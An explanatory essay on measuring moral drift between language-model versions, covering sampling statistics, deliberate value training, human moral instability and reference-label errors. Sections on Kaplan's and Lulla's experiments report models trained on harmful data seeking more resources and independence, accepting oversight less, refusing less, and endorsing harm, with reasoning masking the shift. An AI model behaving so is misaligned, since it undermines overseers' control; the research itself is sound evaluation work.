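The size of the shifts is better evidence that the changes were real. Among Qwen's reliably changed questions, the median shift was 0.90, or nine answers in ten. For Llama, about 300 questions shifted by at least 0.4. Even if both versions had a 50% chance of answering each of the 952 questions correctly, random variation would produce only about 110 shifts that large.

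### One answer compared with ten

Most counts of flips use one answer per version. To see what this misses, Cacioli compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature zero for 1,997 of the questions. The paper gives the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Single answer changed between right and wrong | Single answer did not | Total |
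|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable change | 246 | 179 | 425 |
| No reliable change | 83 | 1,489 | 1,572 |
| Total | 329 | 1,668 | 1,997 |

Comparing single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, or 42%. If a model goes from answering a question correctly nine times in ten to six times in ten, its answers have changed considerably, but its most likely answer may still be the correct one.

Comparing single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change when each question was asked ten times. The paper's abstract misstates this as 25% of unchanged questions, when the correct share is 83 out of 1,572, or about 5%. The 25% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding which changed verdicts to look at, because it estimates how many of the flagged cases would be false leads. Some of the 83 may still be real changes that were too small for ten samples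 to confirm.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, repeat the misstated figure, but their data allow a better comparison. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions 50 times each, and drew one answer at random from each set of 50. Across three pairs of versions, the single answers showed no change on 232 of the 457 questions where the answers had reliably changed (51%). Of the 396 flips in the single answers, 171 (43%) were on questions without a reliable change. Single answers did worse here than in Cacioli's comparison, probably in part because they were drawn at random instead of being each model's most likely answer.

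### A moral case near the line

The index works less well for a close moral case. Suppose the old version calls an act "wrong" nine times out of ten and the new version does so six times. With the Llama pair's pooled error, the index is

(0.6 − 0.9) ÷ 0.085 = −3.5

That is well past −1.96, and a bell curve would produce a value so extreme only about once in 2,400 tries. Fisher's exact test gives a very different result. If the 15 "wrong" and 5 "not wrong" verdicts were dealt at random into two groups of ten, the split would be at least this uneven about 30% of the time (p ≈ 0.30). Fisher's test tends to give high p-values for small samples, but even a less conservative approximation gives about 0.12.

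The two methods disagree because the pooled error is an average over all the questions, and the many questions whose answers never vary pull it down. Llama 3 answered 906 of the 2,000 questions incorrectly every time and 524 correctly every time, so its answers varied between correct and incorrect on fewer than 600. If a version calls a single case "wrong" with probability p and nothing has changed, the error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is √(2p(1 − p)/10), which is largest when p is 0.5.

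The next table shows the results for cases whose probabilities stay the same. In the last column, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable, as Cacioli's stated cutoffs imply for both pairs.

| Probability of "wrong" in both versions | Shift needed at the 5% level | Chance that the index reports a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 1.0 | any shift | 0% |

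A model that is evenly torn on a case, and stays that way, would therefore appear to have reliably changed half the time.

This weakness is also known in clinical testing. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, describe earlier simulations in which assuming the same error for every score led to false findings of change near the middle of a test's range and missed real changes at the ends. They favor versions of the index in which the error depends on the patient's score.

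Cacioli acknowledges that one error cannot fit every question, but replies that estimating the error separately by difficulty finds even more reliable changes, which suggests that the single error is conservative. That may be true of the total number of changes. The many questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong have a smaller error than the pooled one, so separate estimates would let smaller shifts count. But borderline questions have a larger error, so with a fair estimate fewer of them would be flagged. The total can therefore rise even if the index wrongly flags too many borderline questions.

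A moral test would have its own pooled error, which would probably be small on everyday cases and larger if every case were a hard dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models about 200 of their Reddit conflicts 15 times each and measured the spread of the verdicts on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five verdicts equally common). The average spread ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. As with the knowledge questions, the models' verdicts hardly changed on most cases but varied on a minority. A pooled error is least reliable for that minority, which probably includes many of the cases people most want to understand.

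Choosing cases by their old verdicts can also bias the comparison. Among the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at least eight times in ten, 105 got reliably worse answers after the update and none got reliably better ones. Cacioli attributes this partly to regression toward the middle, because scores near the top have little room to rise and some were high only by luck. If researchers select acts that the old version condemned in nearly every sample, the new version will tend to look more lenient for the same reason, even if nothing has changed.

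### How many samples a close case needs

The verdicts on the moral case may have changed despite Fisher's p-value of 0.30. A rough 95% interval for the shift runs from a fall of 66 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the new version may have become far more lenient or hardly changed. More samples would narrow the range. If the shares stayed at 90% and 60%, p would be about 0.06 with 20 samples per version, 0.015 with 30 and 0.001 with 50.

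Xu and Wu call a question reliably changed only if the change is significant under Fisher's test, after correction for the number of questions tested, and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 points. They call it practically equivalent if the whole 95% interval for the shift lies within 20 points of zero, and inconclusive otherwise. Our moral case would be inconclusive. Ten samples per version could never show by this standard that a case on which the model is evenly split had stayed the same, because the interval would extend about 44 points on either side of the measured shift. Fifty samples would barely be enough, and only if the two versions gave nearly identical shares.

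With this stricter method, between 12% and 24% of questions changed reliably, depending on the test and the pair of versions. All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. Xu and Wu also shuffled individual answers between versions instead of exchanging whole sets, so their check tests the amount of change. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as reliably changed. This is stronger evidence than Cacioli's that real changes in both directions underlie small changes in the average. However, Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers still varied, which probably raised the rates.

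Further training of one model can change its answers much less. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained small Qwen models to judge which questions they could answer, and compared 32 attempts per question from before and after the training. Fisher's test found a change in 32 of 4,848 comparisons, all of them in programming. The tests and sample sizes differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show that the method does not find widespread change after every round of training.

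Repeated sampling doesn't remove the effects of format. One of Xu and Wu's tests checks whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the average score on this test fell 3.9 points under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored superficial differences in format.

### Comparing whole scores with a no-drift reference

*The Moving Target* examines more broadly whether a model family's test scores still hold after a new release. It scored three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, using 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 points between neighboring generations, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. The average was 7.68 points even when the two generations had the same number of parameters, so the changes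 did not depend on the models getting larger.

To judge whether 8 points is a lot, the researchers simulated scores for models that had not changed. For each test and prompt template, they pooled the correct answers from all three generations into one success rate, then drew new random scores for every generation from that rate. They repeated this 5,000 times. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, so the real movement was 3.6 times as large. In 99.9% of the simulations, the average movement was no more than 3.30 points.

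The reference is approximate, and the researchers present the comparison as a measure of size, not a significance test. The simulation draws each answer independently, but the audit asked every model the same questions and always took the most likely token. An unchanged model would therefore get almost the same score twice, so the reference probably overstates how much scores would move if the test were repeated. Kaplan measured that movement directly by sampling the same model twice.

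The audit compares whole scores, so it cannot show which answers changed, and the researchers did not keep the individual answers. On a test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0% over three generations. Comparing only the first and third would show a gain of 2.3 points, but not whether the third had returned to the first one's answers or reached a similar score with different ones. Cacioli's method could distinguish these cases if the error it used suited each question.

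Neither Cacioli nor *The Moving Target* retrained a model, so both show differences between particular versions, not between training recipes. Retraining with a new random seed might have changed different answers. A "reliable" change in a moral verdict is therefore one that should persist when the question is asked again, which is only one of the three conditions for moral drift.

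## Models whose values were changed on purpose

Even a reliable change in a model's answers does not show what caused it. When a company updates a chatbot, outsiders do not know whether its values changed, so they cannot check whether changed verdicts are a good measure of changed values. Researchers can instead train a model toward particular values themselves and then see whether its answers change. Experiments of this kind suggest that answers can change when values have not, and can stay the same when values have changed.

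### Training on a known mix of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The groups in each pair differed in party (Democrats and Republicans), education or religion. For each pair, they built eleven training sets, ranging from only one group's majority answers to only the other's in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, with each question worded in 25 ways, and kept half of the questions out of training.

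The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group's majority, excluding answers that match neither group's. A model that copied a mix with 60% Democratic answers would score 0.6. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, Llama 3.1 scored 0.72 on that mix and 0.26 on a mix with 40% Democratic answers. A difference of 20 percentage points in the training data produced a difference of 46 points in the answers.

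Some models then had further training. One method, DPO, shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. Another, GRPO, has the model write several answers and rewards those that choose the desired option. The table shows how much further the models leaned toward the larger group than their training data did, and a negative number means they leaned less. Each figure averages the nine results that Liu and colleagues give for that path (three models and three pairs of groups).

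| Training path | Trained questions, original wording | Questions left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15 points | −5 points |
| Then DPO | +17 points | −7 points |
| Then GRPO | +9 points | −8 points |
| Then DPO and GRPO | +4 points | −10 points |
| Then GRPO and DPO | +13 points | −9 points |

Liu and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer, which magnifies small leanings as a temperature of zero does, so we should expect some exaggeration on the trained questions. But the pattern remained when they compared the full probabilities. When the models learned to reason before answering, their answers stayed close to the mix in the data.

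It is less certain that the models acquired opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the trend usually reversed too, and models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. That would happen if a model had learned that the answer to a question was "2" without learning what option 2 said. Such a change is not moral drift, because it depends on the format of the question. The training did have some effect outside the survey format, since smaller models trained only on the altered models' answers to other tasks, including mathematics problems, leaned in the same direction. But they leaned by only a few points, and a habit of choosing certain option numbers could perhaps spread this way too.

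The random seed affected the agreement score much less than the training data did. Liu and colleagues repeated the political training with three seeds, and the score's typical standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the training path. For Llama with supervised fine-tuning it was 0.042, about a tenth of the 0.46 shift above.

As with accuracy, though, many individual answers can flip between seeds while the overall score stays steady. Suppose two training runs produced models that answered each of the test's 100 political questions by tossing a coin to choose between the two groups' answers. The models would disagree on about half the questions, yet the standard deviation of the score would be only √(0.25/100), or 0.05, which is within the range Liu and colleagues measured. Chance flips were probably most common near the balanced mix, where supervised fine-tuning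 left the models with little confidence in their answers.

Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and shrank the weight changes from the second stage. This switched 1% of Democratic answers to Republican ones in models that had also leaned Democratic after the first stage, compared with 59% in models that had leaned Republican. The difference is partly expected, because shrinking the second stage's changes moves a model back toward where it was after the first. Even so, a model can give the same answers as another while being much closer to giving the opposite ones.

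### Values learned from ordinary training data

Training data can change a model's stances even if nobody chose the data for that purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through training and repeatedly asked them 550 open questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

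Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, and did so early. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, neutral replies barely changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. Both collections were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of the WildChat answers on these topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive, and the models learned these stances too. A developer who replaces one general-purpose collection with another could therefore change many verdicts by accident, or make the model stop giving verdicts, as GPT-4 did with opinion questions.

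After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers ranked by people or other models. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this training changes stances very little with two common collections of pairs, though their figures for one of them, UltraFeedback, are more mixed. The training method DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they list, but two other methods, PPO and SimPO, raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. These shifts are smaller than the 38 points from WildChat but would be large enough to flip close verdicts.

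The preferred and rejected answers in these collections differ mostly in style, which explains why models learn so little about values from them. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

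Some evidence suggests that the early stages of training also matter most in large commercial models. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on safety tests, which included dilemmas about how an AI should behave. The researchers were surprised by the result and warn that it may not hold for other companies' models. If it does, an update with new supervised fine-tuning data deserves a closer moral check than one that only adds more ordinary preference training.

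### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of 6,000 answers to medical questions, and varied the strength of the change by making anywhere from none to all of the answers subtly harmful. Every set used the same questions, so only the share of harmful answers differed. The main test was unrelated to medicine and measured whether the model would take more resources, access or independence than its task required. Other tests measured whether it accepted being stopped or modified and whether it refused harmful requests.

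The self-interest test has 30 questions in six wordings each, or 180 prompts. In the null test, where every version answered every prompt twice, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

A model that gives a selfish answer to one wording of a question will probably give it to the other five, so the six answers are not independent evidence. To measure how much the result depended on the choice of questions, Kaplan drew 30 questions at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, and did this 10,000 times. Each drawn question kept all six of its wordings. Treating the wordings as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three and made the error bars up to 1.7 times too narrow. Likewise, if a verdict flips in all six versions of one moral dilemma, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

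The smallest shift that a test can reliably detect follows from its standard error:

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little, so the test could detect a shift as small as about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama (which has no reasoning mode), the answers varied more and the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

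### A change that disappeared when the model reasoned

The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model gave the acceptable answer on self-interest than the same model did when trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
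| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on could have reported that any drift was probably under 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights shifted by ten times that much.

Kaplan reports shares of acceptable answers rather than flips, but the figures allow a rough conversion. A drop of 30.4 points means that at least 30% of the verdicts differed. Averaged over questions, excess disagreement equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts across questions. With reasoning off, the squared average shift alone is 0.304², or about 9 points. With reasoning on, it is close to zero. The variance also seems to be close to zero, since Kaplan's breakdown of the noise attributed none of it to real differences that varied between questions. A careful count of flips with reasoning on would therefore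 have missed the change too, because there were no hidden flips in opposite directions to find.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the 75% model's shift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off midway. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide some of the change too, though that result is less certain. The model rarely reasoned privately toward a selfish conclusion and then gave a respectable answer; Kaplan found this in only 6 of 349 replies. One possible explanation is that the medical answers contained no reasoning, so training on them mainly changed the model's answers when it doesn't reason first. Another is that reasoning gives the developer's original safety training more influence over the answer.

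With reasoning on, the 75% model could fairly be said to have kept its values, because its considered answers had not changed and people also blurt out things they would reject on reflection. But anyone who used it with reasoning off would see the other behavior. Testing both settings can give a warning sign. Switching reasoning off lowered the share of acceptable answers by about 38 points in the 75% model, compared with about 9 points in the model trained on correct advice.

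A single overall score can hide a change even when reasoning isn't the cause. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared seven traits in the original Qwen and the version trained entirely on harmful advice. Acceptable answers fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting oversight, but the average across all seven traits fell by only 2.6, well within the noise. When Kaplan repeated the test with new questions, the fall in self-interest was smaller, at 12 points, probably because the first run had singled out the traits with the largest apparent changes. A moral test that averages over honesty, fairness, harm and loyalty could likewise miss a change in one of them.

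### Changes without harmful training

Training on correct medical advice also weakened refusals. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless extra training can weaken refusals. A large shift in answers can therefore be a real change in how a model behaves even when nothing in the training data argued for it.

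Measurements of the model's internal activity have the same problem. Kaplan measured how far this activity moved in a direction associated with seeking power. In Qwen, the reading rose steadily with the dose of harmful content. At 75% harmful, it had covered 71% of its full range, the same proportion as the shift in answers with reasoning off. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the model's answers on self-interest worse. Without the matching model trained on correct advice, a researcher could easily have mistaken most of the total movement for an increase in power-seeking.

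These experiments used small models and training data with a large share of harmful advice. Even when 25% of the advice was harmful, Qwen's 4.7-point shift with reasoning off was within the noise. Most proportions were tested with only one training run, and those runs shared a seed. Two Llama runs with entirely harmful advice and different seeds produced similar shifts of 31 and 25 points, so the main effect does not seem to depend on the seed. It is harder to say how larger models would behave. Kaplan cites a study in which similar training affected a 32-billion-parameter model much more than an 8-billion-parameter one, but that study did not compare reasoning on and off in the same model.

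### Deliberate changes and moral dilemmas

None of Kaplan's traits is a moral verdict about a case. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested moral dilemmas on larger models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the models to give the highest-scoring answers on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The combined set had only about 140 items, and none contained an instruction to endorse harming people.

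The models then decided whether to take a harmful action in 20 dilemmas. In half of them, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, so the action is wrong under a rule against harm but right if the goal is the best result. In the other half, the action is wrong by both standards.

| | Original models | Trained on the combined questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed harm that leads to a better outcome | 49.6% | 71.9% |
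| Endorsed harm that neither principle supports | 22.3% | 44.3% |

The second row is more informative, because models that had only come to care more about outcomes would have endorsed more harm in the first kind of dilemma but not in the second. A habit of agreeing is also an unlikely explanation, because Lulla and colleagues balanced the training answers between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

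Both averages rose by about 22 points, so at least 22% of the verdicts differ between the original and altered models. The guaranteed excess disagreement is only 0.22², or about 5 points, so this measure makes a doubling of support for pointless harm look minor. Lulla and colleagues asked every question five times but trained only one model of each kind from each original, so they cannot show how much training with a new seed would have changed the results.

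Training can also move verdicts toward a chosen moral theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for reasoning and deciding as a utilitarian would (by the outcome) or as a deontologist would (by duties and prohibitions). On unseen ambiguous dilemmas, its alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The scores come from a formula that compares the model's agreement with three theories and can stretch small differences, so these gains are not the shares of verdicts that changed. For example, a model that agreed with one theory 80% of the time and with the other two 60% of the time would score 0.79 for the first if the formula's adjustable setting were 0.1. At a setting of 1, no change in verdicts could raise a score by more than 0.42. Both reported gains are larger, so An and Du must have used a setting that stretches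 the differences.

In all of these experiments the researchers knew which way they had pushed the model, and they could expect most of the flips to go that way. Ordinary updates combine many changes, and their flips may go in both directions, as the gains and losses in Cacioli's knowledge tests did. The direction of the flips is therefore useful evidence. If an update flips 140 verdicts by independent chance alone, about 70 should become harsher and 70 milder. A split of 100 to 40 would be about five standard deviations from even. It would still need checking, because a new preference for the word "no", or a seed that happened to make the whole model stricter, could also produce it.

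## How often people change their own moral verdicts

Even if most flips go in one direction, they do not show that the new verdicts are worse. The negative flip rate that Yan and colleagues use is valid only if the labels are correct, which is fairly safe to assume for a photo of a cat. Labels for moral cases usually come from people, who also change their answers.

### Who should get the kidney?

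Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which together took up to two weeks.

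The six repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other. In the two hardest, four facts favored each patient.

The first measure, response stability, is the share of a person's answers that match their most common answer. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

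These percentages look lower than the repeat disagreement used for models because they compare each answer with the person's most common answer, whereas repeat disagreement compares two answers with each other. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had earlier run a similar study with fewer people and up to ten sessions. These are the results for the 52 people in its larger experiment:

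| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers matching the person's usual one |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Contested pair 1 | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Contested pair 2 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 3 | 52.9% | 86.4% |

From these averages and the published spread between people, we estimate that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time on the contested pairs and 1% to 2% of the time on the clear ones.

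Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the third contested pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and used those weights to score the patients. People changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

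The majority verdict on a close case can easily change when the same people are asked again. Suppose each of the 52 people had judged the third contested pair only once. If their changes of answer were independent, the majority would have favored the other patient about 19% of the time and tied another 14% of the time. A new model version that switched patients could therefore be counted as making a negative flip or a positive one, depending on the day the researchers asked the panel.

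People seem to be no steadier than recent chatbots on hard cases. Even the least steady of the three models that Huang re-asked changed only about one verdict in seven. But people and models judged different dilemmas, and the kidney studies reshuffled the patients and facts between askings, which would have made many models less steady too. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to judge the same cases with the same reshuffling.

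### Do people change how they decide?

Someone can waver on a close call without changing their mind about what matters. To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues used a second measure, model stability. For each person, they fitted a simple statistical formula to the 60 answers from each session, which estimated how the facts influenced that person's choices. They then applied the formulas from two sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often they chose the same one:

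model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two formulas agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

A formula based on 60 answers is imprecise, so two formulas for the same person can disagree even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with a simulated person who always applied the same ranked list of rules, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer, and used each lower rule only to break a tie. Formulas fitted to different sessions agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs for the simulated person and 80% to 81% for real people. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore have come from the fitting alone.

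Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. They may be right, but the simulated person never wavered on close calls. A real person who did, while weighing the facts the same way every day, would also have fallen short of 88%. The slight decline over time in the larger study is better evidence of real change, since imprecise fitting should not get worse as the time between sessions grows.

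Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system trained on people's moral preferences should follow legitimate changes in those preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. The two are hard to tell apart, even in their own data. People whose answers were steady tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions, which may be because they had worked out what they cared about or because they were tired and took a shortcut. Their choices would look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

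Checking whether a change lasts doesn't help either. Someone who takes a shortcut out of boredom can keep using it in every later session, and someone who sincerely changes their mind may change it again a week later after hearing a better argument. Likewise, tests for moral drift in models can show that a change lasts, but not whether it is an improvement.

### Other kinds of judgment

The kidney studies gave unfamiliar choices to members of the public, not doctors or patients. But other kinds of moral judgment seem about as unsteady. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others with two questionnaires on general moral attitudes, and found similar stability in all three. When people changed their judgments, it was hard to explain the changes as the result of finding reasons to change their minds.

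The next table shows how often two answers from the same person differed. Boerstler and colleagues cite the range for sacrificial dilemmas from earlier research. The figure for offensive language comes from *Consistency is Key* (2023), in which 16 people labeled the same texts twice, two weeks apart.

| Judgment | Answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Kidney patients, clear pairs | 1% to 2% (estimated) |
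| Kidney patients, contested pairs | about 20% (estimated) |
| Sacrificing one person to save others | 8% to 20% |
| Is this text offensive? | 26% |

The last figure is high partly because the researchers chose texts that earlier readers had disagreed about. On those texts, people agreed with their own earlier answer 74% of the time and with another person's answer 68% of the time. With only one answer from each person, all of this variation would look like disagreement between people, even though much of it comes from people changing their answers.

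The form of the question can also change people's verdicts. In six studies with 719 participants in total, *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found that people's moral ranking of two acts could reverse depending on how they were asked for it. A reference panel should therefore answer the question in the same form as the model does.

### What errors in the reference do to the count

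Suppose for now that every case has a correct verdict, and that the reference gets it wrong on a share e of cases. With two possible answers, a wrong reference turns every real loss into an apparent gain and every real gain into an apparent loss. If the errors are independent of the flips, then

measured negative flips = (1 − e) × true negative flips + e × true positive flips

Take an update that makes 1% of verdicts worse and 13% better, and a reference that is wrong 10% of the time:

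| | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flips | 1% | 0.9% + 1.3% = 2.2% |
| Positive flips | 13% | 11.7% + 0.1% = 11.8% |
| Churn | 14% | 14% |

The measured rate of losses is more than double the true rate, and 59% of the apparent losses (1.3 of the 2.2 points) are improvements. Training the next version to avoid these apparent losses would mostly teach it to repeat old mistakes. Churn is unaffected because it is calculated without a reference.

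The distortion is largest when an update is mostly good. In the earlier example of 1,000 moral cases, the new version had 60 apparent losses and 80 apparent gains. With the same 10% error rate, about eight of the 60 losses would really be improvements, or 14%. If the error rate is known, the true rate can be recovered:

true negative flips = ((1 − e) × measured negative flips − e × measured positive flips) ÷ (1 − 2e)

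For the update in the table, this gives (0.9 × 2.2% − 0.1 × 11.8%) ÷ 0.8 = 1%. The correction gives only the total and doesn't identify which apparent losses are real.

An error rate of 10% is plausible. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had experts check the labels of several language datasets, none of them about morality, and estimated that at least 3% to 15.8% were wrong. The rate may be higher for moral labels. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), philosophers relabeled a random sample from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions, and disagreed with the original label on 19% of the pairs in its section on utilitarianism. Some of those disagreements could be the philosophers' mistakes. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced ETHICS, a panel in India relabeled short everyday cases and matched the American labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers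 suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, not from different values.

The assumption of independent errors is less plausible. Models flip most on close cases, where people are also least reliable, so the reference is probably wrong more often on the flipped cases than on the rest. If its error rate on the flipped cases were 25%, the measured rate of losses in the example would be 4%, and 81% of those apparent losses would actually be improvements.

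Errors in a test's labels can also make a new version look better than it is. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic labeling mistakes more than smaller ones did. A larger language model might likewise learn the habitual mistakes of human raters, and it would then score higher on a test that contained the same mistakes.

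### Can a moral flip be called negative?

So far, "error" has meant a departure from a correct verdict. In moral cases, people may disagree about what the correct verdict is, or whether there is one.

Suppose a father posts videos of his four-year-old's tantrums for his online followers. Last year, seven of ten panel members said this was "not wrong", and the old version of a model gave the same verdict. The new version's verdict is "wrong", which counts as a negative flip. The model's verdicts on parents may have become harsher in general, which would be moral drift. The new verdict may instead reflect the child's interest in privacy, which the panel overlooked. Or public opinion may have changed during the year, after grown children described what such videos had done to them, and the new version may have learned this shift from recent text.

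Asking the same panel again would help, because repeated answers can separate disagreement between people from change within a person (*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026). Suppose panel members changed 30% of their answers over the year but only 20% when asked again after two weeks. The extra 10 points would suggest that some of their views had changed. *Consistency is Key* suggests looking for cases where people agree with one another but not with their own earlier answers. This pattern is rare and usually means a mistake in the data, but it could also appear after a broad shift in values, such as the one that followed the #MeToo movement.

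If opinion has changed, there is a good argument for using the new human verdict as the standard. A model's advice affects people living now, and last year's panel has no special authority over them. Moral progress also depends on people revising their judgments. Most people once accepted child labor, and a model tied to their verdicts would have treated every later objection as a mistake. Developers already recognize that reference answers go out of date. *MORABLES* (2025), a moral reasoning test built from fables, lists "outdated ethical values" in a fable's original moral as a possible flaw in its questions.

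But a population can become crueler or give in to a panic, so a newer verdict isn't always a better one. The model may also have helped change the panel's minds. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's choices about who should get a kidney varied with the type and source of the feedback they received. If panel members have spent a year taking advice from a chatbot, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

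Fixed principles avoid that circularity, and people's principles seem steadier than their verdicts. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers probably encouraged agreement. A principle can also show that a majority is wrong. Opponents of slavery often appealed to principles of equality that their societies already professed but did not apply to everyone.

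People can apply the same principle differently, as in the case of the man with dementia. The utilitarianism pairs in ETHICS use a single standard, that the more pleasant of two situations should rank higher, but the philosophers still disagreed with the original labels on almost one in five pairs. Principles can also conflict, and people revise them when they lead to verdicts they find unacceptable. The philosopher John Rawls described moral reasoning as adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, which he called reflective equilibrium. On that view, a clash between a new verdict and a principle may be a reason to change the principle.

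Others would not call a flip negative when people hold settled but opposing views. A majority verdict hides that opposition, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites work showing that keeping the disagreement in the data can reveal minority views. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to account for such disagreement when testing classifiers. They estimate how often people depart from their own usual answer, remove that noise, and compare the classifier with each person's usual answer instead of one majority label. On a common test for toxic comments, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, even a classifier that matched every majority label would score only 0.73 against individuals' usual answers.

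Applied to flips, the same idea would mean measuring the change in the share of people who agree with the model instead of counting losses. If a new version switched to the less popular patient in the third contested kidney pair, that share would fall by about 6 points. The same switch on the clearest pair would lower it by more than 99 points, but the negative flip rate counts each switch as one loss.

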